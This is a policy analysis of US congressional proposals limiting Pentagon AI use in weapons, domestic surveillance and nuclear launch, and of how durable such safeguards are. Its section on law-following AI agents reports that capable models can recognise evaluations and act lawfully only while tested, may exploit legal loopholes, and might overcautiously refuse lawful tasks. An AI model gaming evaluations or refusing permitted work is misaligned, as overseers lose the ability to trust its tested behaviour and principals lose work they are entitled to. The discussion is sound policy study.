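The Coons-Reed ban on tracking and profiling people without a warrant seems broad at first. It protects anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States, including foreign students and undocumented immigrants. It also applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which appears to cover location records that the Pentagon buys from brokers.

The clause ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The Pentagon maintains that buying commercial data without a warrant is legal, so it could argue that the exception permits the purchases the rest of the clause forbids. A judge might reject that reading because it leaves the ban with little effect. But an agency deciding in secret whether to run a search would probably choose the reading that allows the search. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on warrantless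 monitoring and does not mention the exception.

Schiff's version is much more specific. It names data brokers and bans using AI to infer someone's past, present or expected location without a court order or other legal requirement. It applies to any use with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of such tracking. The word "outcome" covers tracking as a by-product of a larger project, which OpenAI's contractual ban on "intentional" surveillance may miss. Any agency that received the Pentagon's analysis would have to follow the same restrictions. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails for Defense Department’s Use* (2026) traces several of these bans to the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, which Trump rescinded three days before Schiff introduced the bill.

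But the HALO Act has a serious drafting problem of its own. Its general exceptions remove "unarmed platforms" and systems "that are not weapon systems" from several parts of the act, including the surveillance bans. Read literally, the exceptions would exempt most of the tools the bans are meant to restrict, such as models that analyse phone records and unarmed surveillance drones. Another clause applies the bans to "all activities of the Department", including intelligence analysis, so a court might well reject that reading. Congress could remove the doubt by taking the surveillance section off the list of parts to which the exceptions apply.

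### Nuclear launch

Under every version with known wording, AI should not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A bipartisan group including Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck sought a similar ban in 2023. The Coons-Reed ban covers the "decision to initiate the launch". The committee added "or detonation", which would also cover a weapon that has already left its base or aircraft.

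These bans would probably not change current practice, since the Pentagon has already committed to keeping people in that decision, but they would replace a "should" with a prohibition. Schiff's HALO Act goes further by covering the steps that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. However, it bans only "removing a human" from those steps, so it would still allow AI summaries of missile warnings. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets.

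### Who could enforce a breach?

Neither long bill penalizes officials who break its limits or lets an injured person sue. Someone could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, but that act excludes military authority "exercised in the field in time of war", and secret surveillance is hard to prove.

Most of the enforcement would therefore come from inside the Pentagon. The strongest sanction in either bill is in the HALO Act, which would require the secretary to review AI weapons already in service and "immediately cease all use" of any he could not certify as compliant. Yet the next clause calls for him to justify any continued use of the same system while he fixes it, and a separate section requires reports on non-compliant systems still in the field. A secretary who wanted to keep a weapon could cite those provisions as evidence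 that Congress expected some use to continue. Schiff's bill would let staff report misuse confidentially, which might be the only way for Congress to learn about a classified breach.

The Coons-Reed bill relies more on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would have to ensure that AI systems work in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, on top of Hegseth's staff cuts, so the office would struggle to carry out this duty without more money.

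AI companies could help enforce a statutory ban, but only if they found out about the prohibited use. A ban would automatically narrow every contract clause that allows any lawful use, including those agreed by companies that never asked for limits. A supplier could then object on legal grounds rather than on the basis of its own policy, which would also answer Hegseth's complaint about private companies vetoing military decisions.

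Congress could back limits on the Pentagon's own use of AI with more forceful tools, some of which the committee used in the same defence bill. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based nuclear missiles. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, a law that controls federal spending. The Coons-Reed limits on AI include no such ban. Under the committee's bill, AI suppliers could also face fines and contract termination if they misuse government data, for instance by training commercial products on it without permission.

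### From the committee to the compromise

The House started first, and its Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee had already published subcommittee proposals for a framework to deploy new AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous and AI systems. Unlike the Senate's approach, these proposals leave the Pentagon to write most of the substance. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National* presents the bill as bipartisan work to field capabilities faster while keeping congressional oversight. The full House passed the bill on July 22.

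The Senate committee finished its draft on June 10. Its Republican majority accepted the AI framework into the base text, so the framework did not depend on a close vote over a Democratic amendment. The draft has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and AI, with the same title as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill, and another on human oversight of the use of force. It combines several requirements:

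- staff must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force;
- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it or take manual control;
- the Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- a surveillance clause restricts the use of AI on people at home;
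- a central repository must track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The parts on records and manual control would be more useful than the phrase about judgment, because an inspector can check whether a log exists or whether a stop button works. "Responsibility" is the weakest of the terms on human involvement, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon he had no practical chance to control.

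The committee told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, and supported a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The same draft covers software agents, competition among AI suppliers and the effects of AI on soldiers' skills, and it contains a version of the reporting rules for large AI contractors. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, but the committee and the Pentagon were much closer on autonomous weapons than that disagreement suggests.

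On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, and Reed released the negotiated text. The committee described it as based on the House-passed bill and the version the committee had reported in June, which suggests that the full Senate had never passed the AI framework. The announcement does not mention the framework or which limits survived. The House text of the same date was a draft without a bill number, and both chambers still had to vote on it before it could go to the president.

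Several sections of the December draft promote autonomy, including standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Whether the Senate limits survive depends mainly on the general provisions in title X, the cyber and AI provisions in title XV and the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators normally explain what they kept or dropped. Negotiators sometimes replace a rejected rule with a request for a report or briefing, which would inform Congress but would not restrict any military use of AI.

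### Flexible standards or firm prohibitions?

Coons and Reed argue that China and Russia are moving quickly, so the United States needs speed as well as care. They call human oversight "the foundation" of confident adoption rather than something that slows it. A commander who knows that a system has passed demanding tests may be more willing to use it. A flexible standard also suits different kinds of weapons, since some leave people much less time to decide than others.

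Firm rules also turn small drafting errors into operational problems. Schiff's ban on inferring emotions expressly covers uses that support the health of consenting federal staff, so it could prevent a military clinic from using AI to look for signs of depression in a willing patient. The bill may have been meant to exempt that use. An agency can correct such a mistake in its own policy within weeks, but correcting a statute takes another act of Congress.

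Schiff argues that the military cannot rely on technology alone when mistakes can kill. His office said he consulted industry, defence experts and humanitarian organisations before introducing the bill. Another argument for firm limits is that the officials who decide what counts as "appropriate" work for a secretary who rewards fast deployment, and they may judge a weapon during a war. A clear ban gives a military lawyer a rule to cite when a superior wants to go ahead.

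The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agrees with those who want legislation now. Its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 defence act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's compliance with the law. The defence act is a sensible choice because Congress passes one every year, while a separate AI bill could wait indefinitely. But "robust guardrails" could describe either the Coons-Reed approach or Schiff's, and the practical difference between them is mostly in the wording.

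The case for flexibility is strongest for weapons, where a fixed rule about human control could leave a crew defenceless. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, because an analyst who wants to identify everyone near a naval base usually has time to ask a judge, and Congress could write an exception for emergencies. A nuclear launch decision is narrow enough for a flat ban. Congress could therefore combine firm rules on surveillance and nuclear launch with a flexible standard for weapons, as long as that standard included specific duties, such as keeping records and preserving a way to stop the weapon. The committee's June draft comes fairly close to this on weapons and nuclear launch, but much less so on surveillance.

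### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) explains. Any of these bills not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Reed would be in line to lead the Armed Services Committee and Coons the defence spending subcommittee, so they could put their framework into next year's bills from the start. Coons could also attach limits to the Pentagon's funding, which would make those limits easier to enforce.

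Schiff's stricter surveillance rules would have a better chance of a committee vote too. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but notes that it would need President Trump's signature. Democrats would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill, which would take two-thirds of both houses to override. These hurdles favour limits that some Republicans have already accepted, such as the committee's nuclear ban, over a broad warrant rule that the Pentagon would resist.

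## Which safeguards would survive a change of administration?

A statute is the only rule the government could write for military AI that a new president couldn't cancel alone. Even a statute can fail if it gives officials a broad waiver, if nobody outside the Pentagon learns of a breach, or if no court can hear a complaint. So for each instrument in the table, it matters who can cancel it, who can waive it, who would learn of a breach, and whether a court could hear a complaint.

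| Instrument | Who can undo it? | How quickly? | Who would learn of a breach? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department directive | Any later secretary | Days | Mostly people inside the department | The chain of command |
| Presidential memorandum | Any later president | At once | The White House and the agencies | The president |
| Standard contract clause set by regulation | The agency, or Congress | Months, or days by class deviation | The supplier, if it can see the use | The supplier, mostly for money |
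| Statutory limit with a waiver | Congress; in a single case, the official who holds the waiver | Usually years; a waiver takes hours | Whoever the statute says must get notice | Congress, or a court if someone can sue |
| Spending ban | Congress, by repeal or by not renewing it | Often at the end of the fiscal year | Budget officials and auditors | Auditors can report; prosecutors can charge |
| Duty to notify Congress | Congress | Usually years | A few committees, often in secret | Congress, through hearings and funding |
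| Inspector-general review | The president can remove the inspector | 30 days | The inspector, then Congress | Nobody directly; inspectors only recommend |
| Right to sue | Congress | Usually years | The injured person, if the use comes to light | A judge |

### Rules that the executive can rewrite

President Trump cancelled the Biden framework with one clause of NSPM-11, and a secretary can replace a directive just as easily. A president who wanted tighter limits could also impose them on the first day in office in January 2029, but they would last only until a president who disagreed took over.

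A standard contract clause is somewhat harder to remove, because changing a procurement regulation normally requires public comment and signed contracts keep the old clause. But agencies can depart from the regulation through class deviations, and the Congressional Review Act lets a new president and simple majorities in Congress cancel recent regulations. In August 2016 the Obama administration finished a procurement rule that made bidders disclose violations of labour law. Congress repealed it under the act, and Trump signed the repeal in March 2017. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a substantially similar rule without a new statute. An AI clause that the Pentagon finished in late 2028 would run the same risk of repeal.

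Inspectors general have a firmer legal basis, because Congress created them by statute to audit and investigate departments from within. The president can still remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without that notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again. The secretary of defense can also stop the Pentagon's inspector from looking into intelligence matters or operational plans on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. An inspector with access to a model's logs might find a forbidden use that the supplier would not see, but could not order anyone to stop it.

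### Limits that only Congress can lift

Interrogation rules show how a policy can become durable. After the abuses at Abu Ghraib, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which ended harsh interrogations, according to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*. The act restricted the Pentagon, but not the CIA, to the techniques in an Army field manual. President Obama extended the restriction to the CIA by executive order in 2009, and Congress wrote that extension into statute in 2015. When Trump took office 14 months later, having promised to bring back waterboarding, he could not do so by order.

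Congress could treat Directive 3000.09 in much the same way. The interrogation statute names the manual and requires the Pentagon to publish revisions 30 days before they take effect. An AI statute could set the directive's main requirements as a minimum and let the department update the rest in public. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised autonomy rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. Congress should probably review the rules before doing so, because a weak rule would become as hard to remove as a strong one.

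A broad waiver can make a statutory safeguard much less durable. If a statute bans a use but lets the secretary waive the ban for national security, the next secretary can lift it quickly without Congress repealing the statute. The military needs some flexibility in an emergency, so Congress could allow waivers but make each one expire after 90 days, limit it to one system and require notice before the system goes into use.

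Spending bans are simple to write and are backed by criminal penalties, but most expire with the funding they apply to. The November draft of the defence spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) covers only the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027. A yearly ban can last for years if Congress keeps renewing it. Since 2011, under presidents of both parties, Congress has barred the Pentagon from spending money to bring Guantánamo detainees into the United States.

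Another Guantánamo rule, which required 30 days' notice to Congress before a detainee transfer, was less effective. In 2014 the Pentagon exchanged five Taliban detainees for a captured American soldier without giving that notice. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the department had violated both the spending law and the Antideficiency Act, but prosecutors charged nobody. Notice works best when the committees are willing to act on it, and they often aren't. After Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Congress passed a law that requires a secretary to give Congress a "reason" for such a firing, which Executive Functions calls a very weak response.

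*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes a stronger kind of statute, which would ban advanced AI from certain domestic uses, such as criminal investigations, intelligence-gathering and military deployments, unless Congress passed a law approving the particular system. The president would first submit the system's design, test results, safeguards and permitted users. An approval could expire on a set date or become void if the executive ignored a condition. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. Narrow AI systems and testing would not need individual approval.

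This proposal changes what happens when Congress is deadlocked. At present, an agency can keep using AI until Congress agrees to stop it. Under O'Keefe's scheme, a protected use could not begin until Congress agreed to allow it, and a new administration could not extend an approved system to riskier work by itself. Because the approvals would be ordinary laws, they would also avoid the constitutional problem with letting one committee block a weapon. O'Keefe accepts as reasonable the objection that a polarised Congress might block useful systems or judge them badly. O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staff, to give members technical advice, which would help with expertise but not with deadlock. The scheme therefore seems better suited to a few dangerous domestic uses than to weapons, which the military may need to update during a war.

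### Can Congress bind a commander in chief?

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the forces and make rules for their "Government and Regulation". The Cato Institute therefore argues that Article I clearly lets Congress settle the questions behind the Anthropic dispute.

The leading case on conflict between presidential and congressional power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and "at its lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. Much military AI now falls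 into the uncertain category because Congress has written so few limits. A president who ignored a statutory ban would be in the weakest position.

The Supreme Court has enforced limits set by Congress on military operations before. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the president's orders also covered ships coming from those ports. The Court held a captain liable for damages even though he had followed the president's orders. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court said that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly imposed under its own war powers.

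A president would argue that choosing how to fight an enemy is the core of command. When President Bush signed the 2005 interrogation law, he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. Presidents sometimes win even against a statute, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned the recognition of foreign governments. The argument from command seems strong against a law requiring a committee to approve each strike. It is much weaker against a general ban on a type of weapon, and weaker still against limits on surveillance at home. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would be a closer case, especially if it left a ship unable to defend itself.

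Enforcement is a bigger problem than validity. A person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury, and secrecy can make that impossible. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, predicts similar trouble with autonomous weapons, because nobody may have standing before an attack and a court may treat the matter as a political question.

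Congress can remove some of these obstacles. It can create a right to sue and let judges examine secret evidence in private. It has to waive the government's immunity explicitly, because a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the surveillance act's existing right to damages does not cover claims against the government itself. Congress cannot abolish the injury requirement, but it could make injuries easier to discover by requiring the Pentagon to tell people, after an investigation ends, that a model had profiled them. Police generally have to give similar notice after a wiretap. Suppliers have an easier time in court because a lost contract is an obvious injury.

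### Rules for disputes with suppliers

Limits on the Pentagon's own use of AI would leave open how it may treat a company that says no. Congress could start by confining the supply-chain powers to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It recently did something similar for biotechnology. According to Fenwick's *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026*, a government-wide ban covers firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as well as firms that a review finds to be both risky and controlled by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A 2024 House bill would have defined risky sources by foreign government control or by links to a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services. It took its list of adversaries from an existing statute, so an administration could not have added a country by itself.

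A rule that covered only foreign actors would not reach American saboteurs. A better rule might cover covert or hostile conduct by anyone, and state that a contract term offered openly is not a supply-chain risk. That would replace the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of section 4713 with Judge Henderson's. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked.

An American company should also get a prompt hearing. Section 4713 already requires notice and a chance to respond, but the D.C. Circuit excused the Pentagon for providing them late. Congress could make any emergency exclusion lapse after 30 days unless an official who took no part in the contract talks had heard the company. Lawyers with security clearances could examine secret evidence. This would take the Pentagon some time, though probably less than defending the Anthropic designation in two courts did.

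Disputes over use need a faster forum than ordinary contract law provides. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a panel of district judges, randomly drawn from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs AI agents, so that no single judge could change how every agent behaves. Congress could have a similar panel hear disputes between suppliers and the Pentagon. The judges would decide whether the law and the contract allowed a use, not whether it was wise. They could rule only on a real dispute between the parties, because federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Even a 30-day deadline, which is quick for a court, would be far too slow in battle, so the Pentagon would need a way to proceed in an emergency.

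In exchange, suppliers could guarantee continued service. A company that wanted to leave might have to keep its model running for six months, the period Hegseth demanded of Anthropic, while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. The guarantee should cover only the uses the company had already accepted. Otherwise the department could respond to an objection by insisting on the disputed use for another six months.

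The transition would work only if a replacement was ready, and the Pentagon's current suppliers are not interchangeable. Congress could require a second tested model for each critical task. That would be expensive, because someone would have to check both models after every update. If one supplier refused a task, the department could also more easily move it to a more willing one.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

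Contracts and courts depend on people noticing that something is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues want to build part of the restraint into AI agents themselves. They point out that a president who wants to break the law currently needs the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse. Ghiotto (2025) describes the military as the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival, provided the orders are unlawful. "AI henchmen", O'Keefe and colleagues' term for agents that simply obey their controllers, would weaken that check.

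If a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine and the prisoner loses his sight, he can sue the warden. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff it deceived are not liable and the state has immunity.

A "law-following" agent would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. The government would have to test the agent before giving it a sensitive post, much as it bars people with certain convictions from joining the FBI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that the test has to cover how the agent responds to instructions to break the law. Congress could also let people sue the federal government for harm caused by agents that failed to meet the standard, and courts could set aside official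 orders that such agents produced.

Built-in refusal does well on the last two of the four tests, since it can stop a breach before it happens and does not depend on an outsider discovering one. It does badly on the first two because whoever can retrain or replace the model can quickly remove the safeguard. It would therefore outlast an administration only if a statute required it and an independent body tested each new version.

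The hardest question is whose reading of the law the agent should follow. Executive Functions explains that the president can decide what the law means for the executive branch. For the attacks on alleged drug boats, of which Lawfare counts at least 35 in 2025, Trump secretly determined that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Most outside experts thought the strikes illegal, but military lawyers had to accept the determination at least formally. An agent that followed the official view would have helped with the strikes, while one that tried to predict a court's decision would have had few rulings to rely on, because courts rarely hear such cases. O'Keefe and colleagues list this conflict with presidential authority as an open question, and Congress would have to answer it before requiring such agents.

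In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can reliably build law-following agents. Experiments have found that capable models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it, so an agent might look lawful in evaluation and act differently later. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and recommends monitoring after deployment as well as testing before it. A second worry is that an agent could follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Teaching it the purpose requires the kind of contested moral judgement that its designers hoped to avoid by relying on law.

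O'Keefe has since conceded that clever agents will find gaps in the law and that a law-following agent may exploit them, because exploiting a loophole is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that conduct that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

More than forty scholars discussed other objections at a Cambridge workshop in 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that the idea would draw attention away from developers' responsibility, and that agents might enforce minor rules far more rigidly than legislators intended. In war, an overcautious weapon could refuse to attack a lawful target and leave friendly troops exposed. But *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* notes that many people think weapons able to refuse orders could comply better with the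 law of armed conflict, for instance by holding fire when civilians are near. The rule on proportionate harm is too vague for a test to settle which outcome is more likely.

Workshop participants agreed more about government than about business. Few disputed that the threat of a lawsuit will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. That is a reason to start with domestic work where the rule is clear and there is time to ask a lawyer. An agent could refuse to open an American's messages without a required court order, record the refusal and pass the request to a person. Military lawyers would still handle the hard cases. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* notes that it may be hard to tell whether AI is allowed to make a judgement that a statute expects a human to make.

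Current supply-chain law discourages suppliers from building agents that refuse illegal orders on their own initiative. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's ability to train refusals into its models as part of the security risk, so a model that refused orders its developer considered illegal might count as further evidence of that risk. The Pentagon would also have reason to object if a private company decided which interpretation of the law the model applied. A statute that specified which laws agents must follow, and who settles doubts about them, would deal with both problems.

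### One dispute under two sets of rules

Suppose that in mid-2028 a Pentagon intelligence component wants to use a company's model to match names to purchased phone records from a city. The contract allows any lawful use but prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, and the company refuses. The department insists, arguing that it is looking for foreign agents and so is not deliberately tracking Americans. A new president takes office on January 20, 2029, with the dispute unresolved.

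The reformed version assumes that Congress has adopted the supplier rules above and requires agencies to get a court order before using AI to identify people in bulk data.

| Question | Who decides under present law | Who would decide under reformed law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use lawful? | The department's lawyers, then the Justice Department, and ultimately the president | A judge, before the matching starts |
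| Does the contract allow it? | A contracting officer or an agreed procedure, with a board or court possibly following later | A panel of judges within 30 days |
| Does the work continue meanwhile? | The department, unless the company's software blocks it | A judge; in an emergency, the department, with a written finding sent to Congress |
| Can the company leave? | Depends on the contract; the government may try to compel supply | The company, after six months of service on accepted uses |
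| Can the department exclude it from other work? | The secretary, with deferential review by the D.C. Circuit | An official outside the talks, after a hearing and on evidence of covert or hostile conduct |
| What can the new administration change? | The policy, the legal opinion and the supplier | The policy and the supplier, but not the court-order rule |

Under present law, the company may never learn that the matching has begun. If it does, it can complain, but Tillipman expects such disputes to end months or years after the contested use. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises agencies on difficult legal questions, could settle the issue inside the government with an opinion that neither the company nor the public sees. The Project On Government Oversight's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* supports a bill that would make such opinions more open.

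The contract binds the United States, so a new secretary would inherit both the clause and the dispute with the company. A secretary who shared the company's view could stop the matching immediately and settle the claim, while one who did not could keep the legal opinion, continue the work and move it to a supplier with looser terms. A change of policy alone would not delete the profiles that already exist.

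Under reformed law, the component would have to go to a judge before it had any profiles, and it might well lose because it has no particular suspect. The panel would then have only the contract to consider, and the company could leave without stopping other military work. The new president could cancel the project but could not restart it without a court order. The main drawback of the reform is that if the order requirement kept the component from finding real spies, the new administration would have to persuade Congress to change it, which could take years.

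### Who should have the last word?

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war. If companies set them, a military with a dozen suppliers could end up with a dozen sets of rules in one operation, none of which voters could change. China's military does not face this problem, because Chinese law requires companies to support the state, as CEPA notes. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted much of the argument when he told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman.

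This is a convincing argument against giving a supplier a veto, but a less convincing one for letting the executive interpret its own limits, because members of Congress are elected too and voters can't punish misuse they never hear about. Executive Functions describes a Pentagon where the secretary has fired senior military lawyers, political appointees have replaced some career lawyers, and courts can't review most of the disputed operations. Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets.

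AI also eases the shortage of skilled staff, such as linguists, that CEPA describes as a practical limit on surveillance. Replacing those people would leave fewer who might object or tell an inspector. The case for outside checks therefore doesn't depend on this administration being unusually lawless, although recent events strengthen it.

These two arguments are compatible if elected officials choose the permitted uses and someone outside the chain of command can check whether the Pentagon has kept to them. But the party in power usually has the least interest in such a check. The former CIA lawyer wrote in the spring that Republicans opposed new laws because the laws would limit a Republican administration; the lawyer hoped the midterms would change this. Democrats now take control of Congress two years before Trump's term ends, and neither party knows who will control the Pentagon's models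 after that.
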